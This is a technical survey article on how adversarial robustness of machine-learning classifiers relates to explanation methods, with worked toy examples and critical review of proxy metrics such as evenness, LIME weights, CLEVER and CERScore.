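# How adversarial robustness and explainability are related in machine learning: proxy metrics, experiments and theory

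## Adversarial robustness, explanations and why they were thought to be connected

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine learning model keeps giving correct answers when someone makes small changes to its inputs designed to cause errors. Explainability is the study of how a model arrives at its answers. One of its main tools is the attribution, which gives each feature of an input, such as a pixel or a word, a number for its contribution to the prediction. For a long time, different researchers worked on the two topics. Around 2018, researchers who had trained image classifiers to resist attack noticed that the attributions of those classifiers also looked clearer. Others have since tried to estimate a model's robustness from its explanations.

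### Adversarial examples and how to measure resistance to them

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that the model gives a wrong answer. In an image, the change can be too small for a person to see. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces demonstrations on spam filters back to 2004. In 2013, two groups independently found adversarial examples for neural networks by following the model's gradient, which lists how fast the output changes as each input feature changes.

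A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker may do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be any wrong answer or a particular one. A malware author, for example, only wants the malware to be classified as harmless. Knowledge ranges from full access to the model's parameters to a limited number of queries. Capabilities mostly concern how large a change the attacker may make, which is usually measured in one of three ways.

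Take a toy spam filter that gives an email two points for each suspicious link and one point for each exclamation mark, stops counting at four points, and flags anything that scores two or more. An email with two links and one exclamation mark earns five points before the cap. To get it through, a spammer has to remove three points (and a hair more). If the counts can take fractional values, the cheapest way to do this depends on the measure:

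- **Largest single change** (the ℓ∞ norm). The limit applies to each feature separately, so it pays to change everything at once. One link fewer and one exclamation mark fewer will do, a change of size 1.
- **Straight-line length** (the ℓ2 norm). The cheapest change removes 1.2 links and 0.6 exclamation marks, and its length is about 1.34.
- **Sum of changes** (the ℓ1 norm). Here the spammer ignores the exclamation marks and removes 1.5 links, a change of size 1.5.

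Each figure is the three-point gap divided by a different measure of the size of the filter's weights, the so-called dual norm.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that a change of straight-line length 1.0 to an image could move one pixel by 255 steps, the full range of brightness, or a thousand pixels by 8 steps each. A different limit suits malware. Melis, Scalas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?*, study a detector that records whether each of more than a million features is present in an app. The sum of changes is then the number of altered features, and an attacker who wants the malware to keep working can alter only a few.

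Once the threat model is fixed, researchers report robustness in one of two ways. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. The other measure is the distance from an input to the nearest point on the decision boundary, where the model's answer changes, given as a mean or median over many inputs. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses robust accuracy. In April 2026 its top model for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, correctly classified 93.68% of unaltered test images and 73.71% under an attack that could change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. An ordinarily trained network scored 94.78% on unaltered images and 0.0% under attack.

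These figures come from running attacks because, as Carlini and colleagues explain, the exact worst case is usually intractable to compute. When an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. The standard test, AutoAttack, therefore combines four attacks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists them as two that follow the gradient of an error measure to increase it, one that looks for the nearest boundary, and one random search that needs no gradients. Even AutoAttack can overestimate robustness. One defence in RobustBench had 18.50% robust accuracy under AutoAttack but 7.40% under a more persistent search.

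An attack on the toy filter can fail even though the boundary is close. The email with two links is above the cap, so tiny changes to it do not move the score and its gradient is zero. An attack that relies on the gradient therefore has no direction to follow. Carlini and colleagues describe the same problem in real defences under the name gradient masking. This matters for what follows because many explanations are also computed from the gradient.

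### Adversarial training and randomized smoothing

Adversarial training is the most common way to make a model robust. For each batch of training data the procedure searches for the permitted change that most raises the model's error, then adjusts the parameters to lower the error on the changed inputs. With parameters $\theta$, inputs $x$, labels $y$, error $\mathcal{L}$ and a set $\Delta$ of permitted changes $\delta$, it seeks

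$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \mathcal{L}(x+\delta, y; \theta)\right].$$

The inner search makes training require a lot of computation, and NIST notes that the method usually lowers accuracy on unaltered data. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same architecture and still found a substantial loss of accuracy, so differences in architecture do not fully explain it.

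Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy with the original, unchanged classifier and returns the most frequent answer. Cohen and colleagues proved that this answer cannot change within a certain straight-line distance of the input. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the winning class takes at least a share $p$ of the votes, with $p$ above one half, the distance is $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, the distance is 0.64 when $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they guaranteed correct answers for 49% of test images at distance 0.5 and for 12% at distance 3.0. The guarantee covers every change within the distance, whereas testing with an attack covers only the changes that were tried.

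### From a prediction to a list of numbers

The simplest attribution is the gradient itself. Drawn as a picture for an image classifier, usually in absolute values, it is a saliency map. Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Explainability*, a tutorial on such methods, describe two common refinements. Gradient times input multiplies each feature's rate of change by the feature's value. Integrated gradients starts from a neutral baseline $x'$, such as a black image, moves in a straight line to the actual input $x$ and averages the gradient of the score $S$ along the way:

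$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha.$$

LIME and SHAP need no gradients. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, switches off different combinations of input features and records the model's score for each version. It then fits a linear formula to these scores, giving more weight to versions close to the original input, and uses the coefficients as the explanation. SHAP, from 2017, uses the Shapley value from game theory. It adds the features one at a time, measures how much each one changes the score, and averages each feature's changes over all possible orders.

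The toy filter is small enough to work out all five by hand. The table uses an empty email as the baseline, and for LIME it halves a version's weight for each feature switched off.

| Method | No links, three exclamation marks (score 3): links / marks | Two links, one exclamation mark (score 4): links / marks |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0 / 3 | 0 / 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0 / 3 | 3.2 / 0.8 |
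| LIME | 0 / 3 | 3.33 / 0.33 |
| SHAP | 0 / 3 | 3.5 / 0.5 |

For the email without links, the gradient is larger for links because adding one would change the filter's output. The other methods give credit only to features that are present. For the email above the cap, the gradient is zero for every feature. This correctly describes the effect of very small changes but doesn't explain why the filter flagged the email. The last three methods all attribute most of the result to the links, though the exact share differs. The methods differ because they measure slightly different things, not because any of them is wrong, so researchers who report a correlation between "explanations" and robustness always have to specify the explanation method.

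### What makes an explanation good

Researchers measure at least four properties of an attribution. *Sparsity* is how much it concentrates on a few features, and *evenness* is the opposite. *Stability* is how little the attribution changes when the input changes slightly. *Faithfulness* is how well it reflects what the model uses. A common test of faithfulness deletes the features with the highest attributions and checks whether the model's performance drops sharply.

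The remaining property is resemblance to what people see, which researchers judged by eye for years. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019) introduced a numerical measure of it, called alignment, in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*. Alignment is the absolute value of the inner product of the image and its saliency map, after scaling the map to length one. It is large when the structures of the image reappear in the map. As they point out, it also depends on how the image is encoded, so it only roughly approximates human judgement.

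An explanation method can have some of the four properties and lack others. A method that returned the same map for every input would be perfectly stable but explain nothing. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method, makes attractive pictures partly by reconstructing the input image, and Nielsen and colleagues report that its maps barely change when random numbers replace the learned parameters in the network's top layers. Even two tests of the same property can conflict. The tutorial cites work by Tomsett and colleagues, who tested faithfulness on CIFAR-10 in two ways, deleting either the most important or the least important pixels first. The two scores correlated poorly, and the ranking of explanation methods changed from image to image.

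The stability of explanations is easy to confuse with the robustness of predictions, because people use the word "robust" for both. Whether models with robust predictions have better explanations is a separate question from whether an explanation itself resists manipulation. Attackers can change an attribution without changing the prediction. In the spam filter, suppose an email earns 4.1 points before the cap and a spammer lowers that to 3.9. The filter still flags the email by a comfortable margin, but the gradient jumps from (0, 0) to (2, 1), so the explanation is not robust even though the prediction is.

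### An "unexpected benefit"

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) reported the observation that connected the two fields. The paper is mainly about the trade-off between robustness and accuracy, but it also describes unexpected benefits of robustness. It plots the gradient of the error with respect to each pixel for ordinary and adversarially trained networks, using handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet. The ordinary networks' gradients looked like noise. The adversarially trained networks' gradients followed edges and other features that a person would pick out, with no processing beyond scaling and clipping. When an image was moved a long way along the gradient of a robust network, it began to look like a member of another class, whereas the same procedure on an ordinary network gave a noisy version of the original.

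They suggested this happens because people ignore tiny changes to pixels, so a network forced to ignore the same changes has to rely on features closer to the ones people use. This explanation is plausible, but they called the experiments behind it "only exploratory". Two years later, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review, still remarked that claims about robust models seeing as humans do rested mostly on visualizations.

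The same paper illustrates the mechanism with a small mathematical example. One feature matches the correct label 95% of the time, and many others are each weakly correlated with it. An ordinary classifier averages the weak features and gets more than 99% of cases right. An attacker who may shift every feature a little can reverse all the weak correlations at once, and accuracy drops below 1%. Adversarial training produces a classifier that relies on the one strong feature and scores 95% with or without the attack. Any accurate attribution method would show weight moving from many features to one.

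Melis and colleagues expect the opposite, that robust malware detectors should have *more* even explanations. If an attacker can alter only a few features, a detector that spreads its weight over many of them should be harder to fool. The two arguments don't contradict each other, since one assumes an attacker who changes every feature slightly and the other an attacker who changes a few features completely. Applying either expectation to the other setting would therefore predict the wrong direction.

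### Explanations in place of attacks

If explanations carry information about robustness, they might save a good deal of testing. According to *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023), Cohen and colleagues classified 100,000 noisy copies of each test image to certify it. *Auto-ART* (2026), an automated testing framework, runs 100 gradient steps by default in one of its standard attacks. It repeats its tests under all three measures of perturbation size because a model can pass one and fail another, though it first screens models with checks that need less computation. By contrast, a plain gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the network.

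Better explanation methods save less computation. Nielsen and colleagues put integrated gradients at 50 to 200 steps, which is about as much computation as a single attack run. Besides speed, a proxy metric (an easily computed quantity that stands in for the one of interest) could offer independence from the choice of attack, which is the weak point of every attack test. A proxy based on masked gradients would not have this advantage. Proxies for robustness also predate the use of explanations for this purpose. Cohen and colleagues mention earlier work that estimated adversarial robustness from robustness to random noise.

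How useful such a proxy is depends on whether it correlates with robustness between models or within a model. In a between-model correlation, models with higher average robustness also have higher average explanation scores. In a within-model correlation, the inputs on which a single model is more robust also have higher explanation scores. The first can easily occur without the second. Suppose model A has three inputs at distances 1, 2 and 3 from its decision boundary, with explanation scores of 3, 2 and 1, while model B has distances of 4, 5 and 6 and scores of 6, 5 and 4. Average distance and average score both rise from 2 in A to 5 in B, yet within each model the most robust input has the lowest score. Someone could therefore use the explanation score to choose between A and B, but would flag the wrong inputs if they used it to find the vulnerable ones in model B.

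Etmann and colleagues found a milder version of this in real networks. They retrained an ImageNet classifier with a penalty on large gradients, which makes networks more robust, using seven different penalty strengths. They trained 16 small networks on handwritten digits in the same way, then attacked 1,000 test images per model. Across the ImageNet models, median alignment rose steadily with median distance to the boundary; on digits it rose and then levelled off. For individual images, alignment and estimated distance were closely correlated on digits but showed no visible correlation in any of the ImageNet models.

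For a linear classifier with no constant term, alignment and distance are the same number at every input, so the researchers attribute the ImageNet result to how far those networks are from linear. They explain that the medians can still rise because the inner product of image and map, before its sign is dropped, is centred near zero on ImageNet. The median alignment therefore measures only how widely the values scatter, and that scatter can grow from model to model without indicating which images are safe. The between-model result is also weakened by the ImageNet models differing in only one setting, because anything else that setting changes will correlate with robustness just as well.

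## Correlation studies: explanation scores used in place of attack tests

Melis and colleagues ran one of the most detailed tests of whether an explanation score can replace attack tests. They expected malware detectors with more evenly spread attributions to be more robust, and looked for this link both within and between models. Other researchers have tried the size of LIME weights, or the distance to a counterfactual explanation (a similar input that gets a different answer). Several robustness estimates that use neither attacks nor explanations provide a baseline for all these scores.

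### Evenness in Android malware detectors

The apps come from two collections. Drebin has 121,329 harmless apps and 5,615 malicious ones from 2010 to 2012, and Tesseract has 116,993 and 12,735 from 2014 to 2016. The malware in Tesseract is harder to recognise. Only 4 to 10 antivirus scanners flag most of it, compared with 30 to 35 for most of Drebin's malware.

In each of five runs, the researchers trained five classifiers on 60,000 apps. Four are linear, meaning they add up one weight for each feature present in the app, plus a constant, and flag the app if the total is zero or more. These four are a support vector machine (SVM), logistic regression, ridge regression and Sec-SVM, an SVM from earlier work that caps the size of every weight to resist attacks. The fifth, an SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, is nonlinear and scores an app by its similarity to training examples.

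The attacker may add features to an app but not remove any. If the attacker adds $\varepsilon$ features to each of $n$ malicious apps, and $\ell_i$ is the classifier's error on app $i$ afterwards, robustness at that attack size is

$$R(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-\ell_i}.$$

An app contributes 1 to the sum when the error is 0, 0.37 when it is 1, and 0.05 when it is 3. Melis and colleagues call the average of $R$ over several attack sizes the adversarial robustness metric.

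They measure evenness in two ways. Cumulative evenness starts from $F(r,k)$, the share of the total absolute attribution that the $k$ largest attributions hold. Peak evenness is the average absolute attribution divided by the largest one. For $m$ attributions,

$$\mathcal{E}_1 = \frac{2}{m-1}\left[m - \sum_{k=1}^{m} F(r,k)\right], \qquad \mathcal{E}_2 = \frac{1}{m}\cdot\frac{\sum_i |r_i|}{\max_i |r_i|}.$$

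For example, if four attributions are 0.25 each, the shares $F$ are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, which add up to 2.5. Cumulative evenness is then $\mathcal{E}_1 = \frac{2}{3}(4 - 2.5) = 1$. Peak evenness $\mathcal{E}_2$ is also 1, because the average equals the maximum. If the attributions are instead 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the shares add up to 3.4, so cumulative evenness falls to 0.4 and peak evenness to 0.25/0.7, or about 0.36. Doubling every attribution changes neither measure, since neither depends on overall size.

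The table shows Spearman correlations, which compare two rankings, between cumulative evenness and robustness across the apps given to one classifier. The explanations come from integrated gradients.

| Classifier | Drebin | Tesseract |
|---|---|---|
| RBF SVM | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Sec-SVM | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Logistic regression | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Linear SVM | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| Ridge regression | 0.47 | 0.26 |

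Gradient times input gives the same numbers for the linear classifiers, because the two methods coincide there, and also gives 0.94 for the RBF SVM on Drebin. The correlation is weaker on Tesseract for every classifier, and weakest for ridge regression with peak evenness, where the Pearson correlation (which measures how close the points lie to a straight line) is only 0.10. This is probably indistinguishable from zero, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.10 to 0.29 if the sample has about 100 apps. That sample size fits the p-value of 0.709 that Melis and colleagues report for a different correlation of 0.04. They also write that every p-value for these two methods on Tesseract is below 0.01, but their table lists several only as below 0.1.

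The plain gradient does much worse. For a linear classifier, it is the list of weights, which is the same for every app, so evenness is constant and no correlation exists. For the RBF SVM, the Pearson correlation with cumulative evenness is 0.04 on Drebin and −0.78 on Tesseract. Using this score to find vulnerable apps in Tesseract would mostly pick out robust ones. So the choice of explanation method can reverse the result even when the classifier, data and evenness formula stay the same.

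The researchers also compared models by their average evenness and their average detection rate as the attacker added 1 to 50 features. As within models, the two rose together for gradient times input and integrated gradients, with most p-values below 0.01, but hardly at all for the plain gradient. However, the comparison covered only five learning algorithms, and one of them, Sec-SVM, is designed to spread its weights evenly. Its cap on each weight, typically 0.25, limits both how much one feature can dominate an explanation and how far one added feature can lower the score. An attacker needed to add more than 20 features on average to fool it. This is good evidence that the cap works, but weaker evidence that evenness would identify a robust detector built another way.

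### Does the initial score explain the correlation?

A linear classifier has the same weights for every app, so evenness can vary between apps only because they contain different features. But the attacker adds features that the app does not contain, and gradient times input gives all of those an attribution of zero. It is therefore unclear how the explanation can predict the outcome of an attack if it leaves out every feature that the attacker will use.

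The app's score before the attack is the likely answer. To lower the score, the attacker adds the absent features with the most negative weights. An app contains only a small fraction of the possible features, so the most useful additions are nearly the same for every app, and a given number of them lowers every score by nearly the same amount. If each addition removes 0.25 points, an app that starts at 2.9 needs 12 additions to drop below zero and one that starts at 0.9 needs 4, however even their explanations are. The exceptions are apps that already contain some of the most useful features, since the attacker can't add those again. Apart from these, evenness can predict robustness within a linear classifier only to the extent that it correlates with the initial score.

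There is a reason why it would track it. Suppose that every feature in an app counts towards "malware" and the classifier has no constant term. The attributions then add up to the initial score $f(x)$, and peak evenness becomes

$$m\,\mathcal{E}_2 = \frac{f(x)}{\max_i |r_i|}.$$

In Sec-SVM, the largest attribution usually equals the cap, which is also the most that adding one feature can lower the score. The right-hand side is therefore roughly the number of features the attacker needs to add.

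Two apps that Melis and colleagues describe show when this works. In the first, from the FakeInstaller malware family, Sec-SVM's largest attribution is 3.51% of the total. The formula gives 100/3.51, or about 28 additions, and the attacker needed 31. In the second, from the Plankton family, the largest attribution is 0.93% of the total, which gives about 108 additions, but 39 were enough. Some of Plankton's largest attributions count towards "harmless", so the score subtracts them, whereas evenness uses absolute values and adds them.

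Under Sec-SVM, the same two apps are a counterexample to the main claim that apps with more even explanations need more additions to evade detection. The FakeInstaller app has a cumulative evenness of 73% and evades detection after 31 additions, while the Plankton app has 63% and needs 39. Melis and colleagues nevertheless present the two apps as evidence for the claim.

Two details of the method also affect how to read the correlations:

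- **The value of $m$.** Melis and colleagues state that they used $m = 1{,}000$, but the figures for the two apps fit an $m$ of about 43 and 204, probably the number of features in each app. With a fixed $m$ of 1,000, an app with 43 equal attributions would have a peak evenness of 0.043 and one with 204 would have 0.204. The score would then partly count features.
- **Which apps they explained.** In one place they describe computing evenness on malware drawn from the test set, and in another on the versions that the attacker had altered. If it was the altered versions, someone would have to run the attack before computing the proxy, which would defeat its purpose.

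None of this fully explains the 0.94 correlation for the RBF SVM. In a nonlinear classifier, each added feature changes the effect of the next, so the initial score need not determine the outcome. An easy check would be to correlate the initial score with robustness and then see whether evenness improves the prediction, but Melis and colleagues report correlations only for evenness.

Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, did the first half of this check for image classifiers. They used adversarially trained networks, mostly from RobustBench, for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar set of photographs in 100 classes). For each of 10,000 test images, they compared the gap between the two highest class scores with the distance to the decision boundary, which they estimated with an attack that searches for the nearest boundary point. The rank correlation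 reached 0.86 and was strong for all but two networks. They also proved that a cut-off on the score gap can separate vulnerable from safe images at every attack size only if the two rankings agree exactly. If image A is closer to the boundary than image B but has a larger gap, no cut-off can flag A as vulnerable without also flagging B.

Computing the score gap takes a single forward pass and no explanation. An explanation score proposed for finding vulnerable inputs should therefore be shown to do better than the gap, or to still work for networks like the two exceptions. For those two, Ngnawé and colleagues improved the estimate by training a small additional function on the network's internal features. The score gap is useful only when the network is already fairly robust, because in an ordinary network nearly every image is close to the boundary and there is little to rank.

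Choosing detectors whose explanations spread weight evenly across features would also make those explanations less useful to people. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) treats sparsity as a requirement, because a security analyst cannot investigate many features at once. An explanation that gives each of 200 features half a percent of the total weight may well be accurate, but it gives the analyst little help in deciding where to start.

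### The size of LIME weights

Vora and Samala (2022), in *Scoring Black-Box Models for Adversarial Robustness*, use the size of an explanation instead of its evenness. They wanted a score for models that outsiders can query but not inspect. Robust models should react less to small changes, so their gradients should be smaller. Since outsiders cannot compute the gradient, Vora and Samala substitute LIME's weights. For $n$ inputs with $d$ features each,

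$$\text{brittle-score} = \frac{1}{nd}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert \mathrm{LIME}(x_i)\rVert_1,$$

which is the average absolute LIME weight. A lower score should mean a more robust model.

They first trained three small network designs on handwritten digits, with and without adversarial training, and the adversarially trained version had the lower score each time. Then they scored ready-made models from RobustBench:

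| Dataset | Models | Robust accuracy, least to most robust | Brittle-score, least to most robust | Images scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 0 to 66.56% | 0.6028 to 0.5956 | 3,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5 | 3.95 to 36.88% | 0.6073 to 0.5977 | 3,000 |
| ImageNet | 4 | 0 to 38.14% | 0.74341 to 0.74309 | 100 |

The score ranks the models better than chance would. Apart from one tie, it falls every time robust accuracy rises. An unrelated score would put the four ImageNet models in the right order one time in 24 and the five CIFAR-100 models one time in 120.

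 The agreement is therefore unlikely to be chance.

The differences are tiny, though. On CIFAR-10 the score falls by 1.2% in total, and more than half of that fall is between the undefended model and the least robust defended one. The five defended models score between 0.5984 and 0.5956, although their robust accuracy ranges from 41% to 67%. Two of them tie at 0.5960 despite a four-point difference in robust accuracy. On ImageNet the scores of the three defended models differ only in the fifth decimal place, and they are based on 100 images and reported without error bars. LIME also relies on random samples, so a second run would give slightly different numbers. The score is probably enough to separate defended models from undefended ones, but it is much less clear that it is precise enough for choosing between two defended models.

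The brittle-score also depends on the scale of the model's output. Halving every score a model produces halves the LIME weights, but doesn't change any prediction or the distance to any decision boundary. LIME is only a rough substitute for the gradient, and the two disagreed earlier for the toy spam filter's email above the cap.

The method also saves little computation. Vora and Samala used 1,000 samples per image, or three million model queries for a CIFAR-10 model, whereas a standard gradient attack might take 100 steps per image. The method's advantages are that it needs neither the model's parameters nor correct labels.

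Vora and Samala add that the explanations of their robust digit classifier looked sharper and sparser, the opposite of what Melis and colleagues found. The brittle-score can't distinguish sparse attributions from even ones. For example, the attributions (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) and (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) have the same average size and so the same brittle-score, but their cumulative evenness is 1 and 0.4. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) provides better evidence for sparsity. It reports direct measurements on tabular and image data, which show that training against attacks with a limit on the largest single change made attributions sparser. Robustness thus goes with even explanations in one setting and sparse ones in another. The geometry of the two attacks explains this difference, and *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained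 Neural Networks* (2026) addresses the question for image classifiers.

### CLEVER: an estimate without explanations

Dividing the score gap by the size of the gradient removes the problem of scale. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, built their CLEVER score on this idea. If the model predicts class $c$ for input $x$, no change smaller than

$$\min_{j \neq c}\; \frac{f_c(x) - f_j(x)}{\max_{x' \in B}\lVert \nabla f_c(x') - \nabla f_j(x')\rVert_q}$$

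can alter the prediction, as long as the change stays inside the region $B$ around $x$. The numerator is how far the score has to fall, and the denominator is the fastest rate at which it can fall, measured in the dual norm of the attacker's limit.

In the toy spam filter, the email with two links and one exclamation mark has a capped score of 4, 2 above the threshold. The steepest slope nearby has length $\sqrt{5}$, so by the formula, the straight-line distance is at least $2/\sqrt{5}$, or 0.89. The true distance is 1.34. When the limit is on the sum of changes, the dual norm is the largest entry of the gradient, and the count derived above from peak evenness is a special case of this formula. This may be why evenness works as well as it does for linear detectors.

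For a real network, nobody can search the whole region for the steepest slope, so Weng and colleagues sample random points in it, record the largest gradient in each of 500 batches of 1,024 points, and use extreme value theory (the statistics of maxima) to estimate the largest gradient overall. CLEVER does not depend on the choice of attack, but it requires computing 512,000 gradients per image and target class, far more than the 1,000 iterations the paper allowed a strong attack on ImageNet.

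The CLEVER estimate can also be too high. For Inception-v3, an ImageNet network, it exceeded the size of a successful attack on up to 25% of images, so it was not a lower bound for those images. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives an extreme example, in which each input value is rounded to one of 255 levels before it enters a vulnerable network. The network remains about as vulnerable, but its output now changes in steps and its gradient is zero almost everywhere. CLEVER samples only zero gradients and therefore rates the network as extremely robust. Goodfellow's general point, that an estimated bound is not guaranteed to hold and can fail without warning, applies to every gradient-based proxy here.

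In *On Extensions of CLEVER*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) responded by replacing such a rounding step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. This handles input transformations that the tester knows about, a case Goodfellow had already allowed for. It doesn't address his objection about masking that the tester hasn't noticed.

### CERScore: a proxy or robustness itself?

A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change that would have led to a different outcome, such as "with an income $5,000 higher, your loan would have been approved". *CERTIFAI* (Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh, 2019) finds counterfactuals with a genetic algorithm. The algorithm starts with random inputs that the model classifies differently from the original. It then repeatedly keeps those closest to the original, randomly alters some of their features, swaps features between others, and discards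 any that the model now classifies the same way as the original. CERScore is the average distance between inputs and their counterfactuals.

If distance is measured the same way, CERScore is the mean distance to the decision boundary, one of the two standard ways of reporting robustness. Sharma and colleagues write that a counterfactual is "therefore an adversarial example". CERScore is better understood as the result of an attack that needs only the model's predictions, and like other attacks it overestimates robustness if the search misses a closer counterfactual. The search isn't quick either, since for handwritten digits it used a population of 30,000 images over 1,000 generations.

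CERScore can still differ from ordinary robustness in two ways. For images, Sharma and colleagues measure distance by the inverse of structural similarity, an index of how alike two images look to people, whereas the usual threat model limits pixel changes. They also let users exclude impossible changes, such as a different age, from explanations given to people, but an attacker who submits false data may not face the same restrictions.

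To validate the score, they compared it with CLEVER on three ImageNet networks. The table adds the attack results from the original CLEVER study. Distances are Euclidean, and the attacks target either a random class or the class the model ranks second.

| Network | Attack, random class | CLEVER, random class | Attack, second choice | CLEVER, second choice | CERScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.595 | 0.466 | 0.287 | 0.234 | 1.17 |
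| ResNet-50 | 0.647 | 0.299 | 0.212 | 0.134 | 1.06 |
| MobileNet | 0.603 | 0.439 | 0.190 | 0.144 | 1.08 |

CERScore and CLEVER both rank Inception-v3 as the most robust network and ResNet-50 as the least. With only three networks, two unrelated rankings would match one time in six, and the confidence intervals for ResNet-50 (1.05 to 1.08) and MobileNet (1.06 to 1.09) overlap. More importantly, CLEVER's rankings differ from the attack's. For the second-choice class, ResNet-50 ranks above MobileNet under the attack but below it under CLEVER. For random classes, the two methods rank the three networks in opposite orders. The attack distances are only upper bounds, so CLEVER could be right. But agreement between two proxies is weak evidence when one of them disagrees with the attacks it is meant to replace.

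### Proxies from 2025 and the choice of yardstick

Newer proxies mostly leave explanations out. Song, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *RDI*, look at how a network's internal feature vectors cluster. They compute the average distance of inputs from the centre of their predicted class (IntraD) and the average distance of the class centres from their common centre (InterD), and combine them as

$$\mathrm{RDI} = \frac{\mathrm{InterD} - \mathrm{IntraD}}{\max(\mathrm{InterD}, \mathrm{IntraD})}.$$

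For example, the score is 0.75 when the distance is 4 between classes and 1 within them. Tight, well-separated classes should leave inputs far from the decision boundary. Computing the score took 4.4 seconds on average, compared with 133 seconds for a gradient attack. The score rose with accuracy under attack on five image datasets and one dataset of spoken commands. Almost all adversarially trained networks also scored higher than their ordinary counterparts.

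Song and colleagues retested an older clustering score, ROBY, in the same experiments and found clear outliers on every dataset. They blame ROBY's normalisation, which rescales distances separately for each model and makes the results hard to compare. RDI avoids this problem, but it doesn't measure how far a small change to the pixels moves the feature vector. A network could separate its classes widely and still be so sensitive that a tiny change moves an input from one cluster to another.

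The attacks used as the benchmark were also fairly weak. On CIFAR-10, the gradient attack took ten steps of 0.0025 under a limit of 0.1, so it could cover only a quarter of the permitted change. Weak attacks have misled researchers before. *Auto-ART* reports that retesting more than 50 defended models with AutoAttack gave lower robust accuracy for all but one, often by more than ten percentage points. A proxy that correlates well with a weak attack may therefore predict only which models withstand that attack.

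Two other robustness proxies do not use explanations. *Zero-cost Proxy for Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (Feng, Ou and colleagues, 2025) estimates the robustness of a network design before training, which made the search for robust designs more than 20 times faster. *GREAT Score* averages the size of perturbation a model is guaranteed to withstand over images from a generative model, and its ranking of models correlates highly with RobustBench's. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) does consider explanations, for security classifiers, but examines how stable the explanations are.

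*Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer et al., 2025) uses attacks that need little computation to predict how often more intensive attacks succeed against language models. The predictions had a linear correlation of 0.86 and a rank correlation of 0.97 with the results of a full set of attacks, and took about a thousandth of the computation. Some of the lighter attacks rarely succeeded but still predicted which models the stronger ones would break. An explanation score for language models would have to compete with these attacks on both accuracy and computation.

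## Experiments that make models robust and then examine their explanations

Correlation studies compare models that may differ in many ways. In a more controlled experiment, researchers train two networks with the same architecture on the same data, apply a robustness method to only one, and score the explanations of both. If enough such pairs differ in the same direction, the robustness method is responsible for the difference.

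Adversarial training could change a network's explanations for reasons other than robustness. It also lowers accuracy on unaltered images, makes networks less confident, and trains them on images that ordinary training never includes. The most informative studies therefore add a control, such as a network that is equally inaccurate but not robust, or one made robust by a different method.

### Shape, texture and fine detail

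Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained eleven networks on each of three image datasets. Nine were trained adversarially, in various ways, and one was trained normally. The last was an underfit network that was about as inaccurate on unaltered images as some of the adversarially trained ones but was not robust. They drew saliency maps with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of an image. The maps of the adversarially trained networks were sparser and followed the outlines of objects.

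To find out what the networks relied on, the researchers also repainted the test images in the style of random paintings, which destroys most texture but keeps the overall shape. The table shows some results for Tiny ImageNet, a collection with 200 classes. The last column includes only images that the network classified correctly before the repainting.

| Training | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy under attack (limit 8/255) | Accuracy, repainted |
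|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72% | 0.01% | 7.3% |
| Underfit | 60% | 0.01% | 7.2% |
| Adversarial, limit 1/255 | 69% | 0.18% | 18.3% |
| Adversarial, limit 8/255 | 54% | 14.25% | 18.8% |
| Adversarial, one-step attack, limit 8/255 | 66% | 0.01% | 15.1% |

The underfit network does no better than the ordinary one, so low accuracy doesn't explain the difference. The amount of robustness doesn't explain it either. Training with a limit of 1/255 helped about as much as training with a limit of 8/255, although the network trained with the smaller limit withstood almost none of the attacks in the test. It presumably resists smaller ones. On Caltech-256, another image collection, accuracy on repainted images was 16.8% for the ordinary network, 22.1% for the network trained with a limit of 1/255 and 19.8% for the one trained with a limit of 8/255. Accuracy under attack rose from 1.7% to 31.2% between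 the two adversarially trained networks. Adversarially trained networks therefore rely more on shape than ordinary ones do, but the more robust ones don't necessarily rely on it more.

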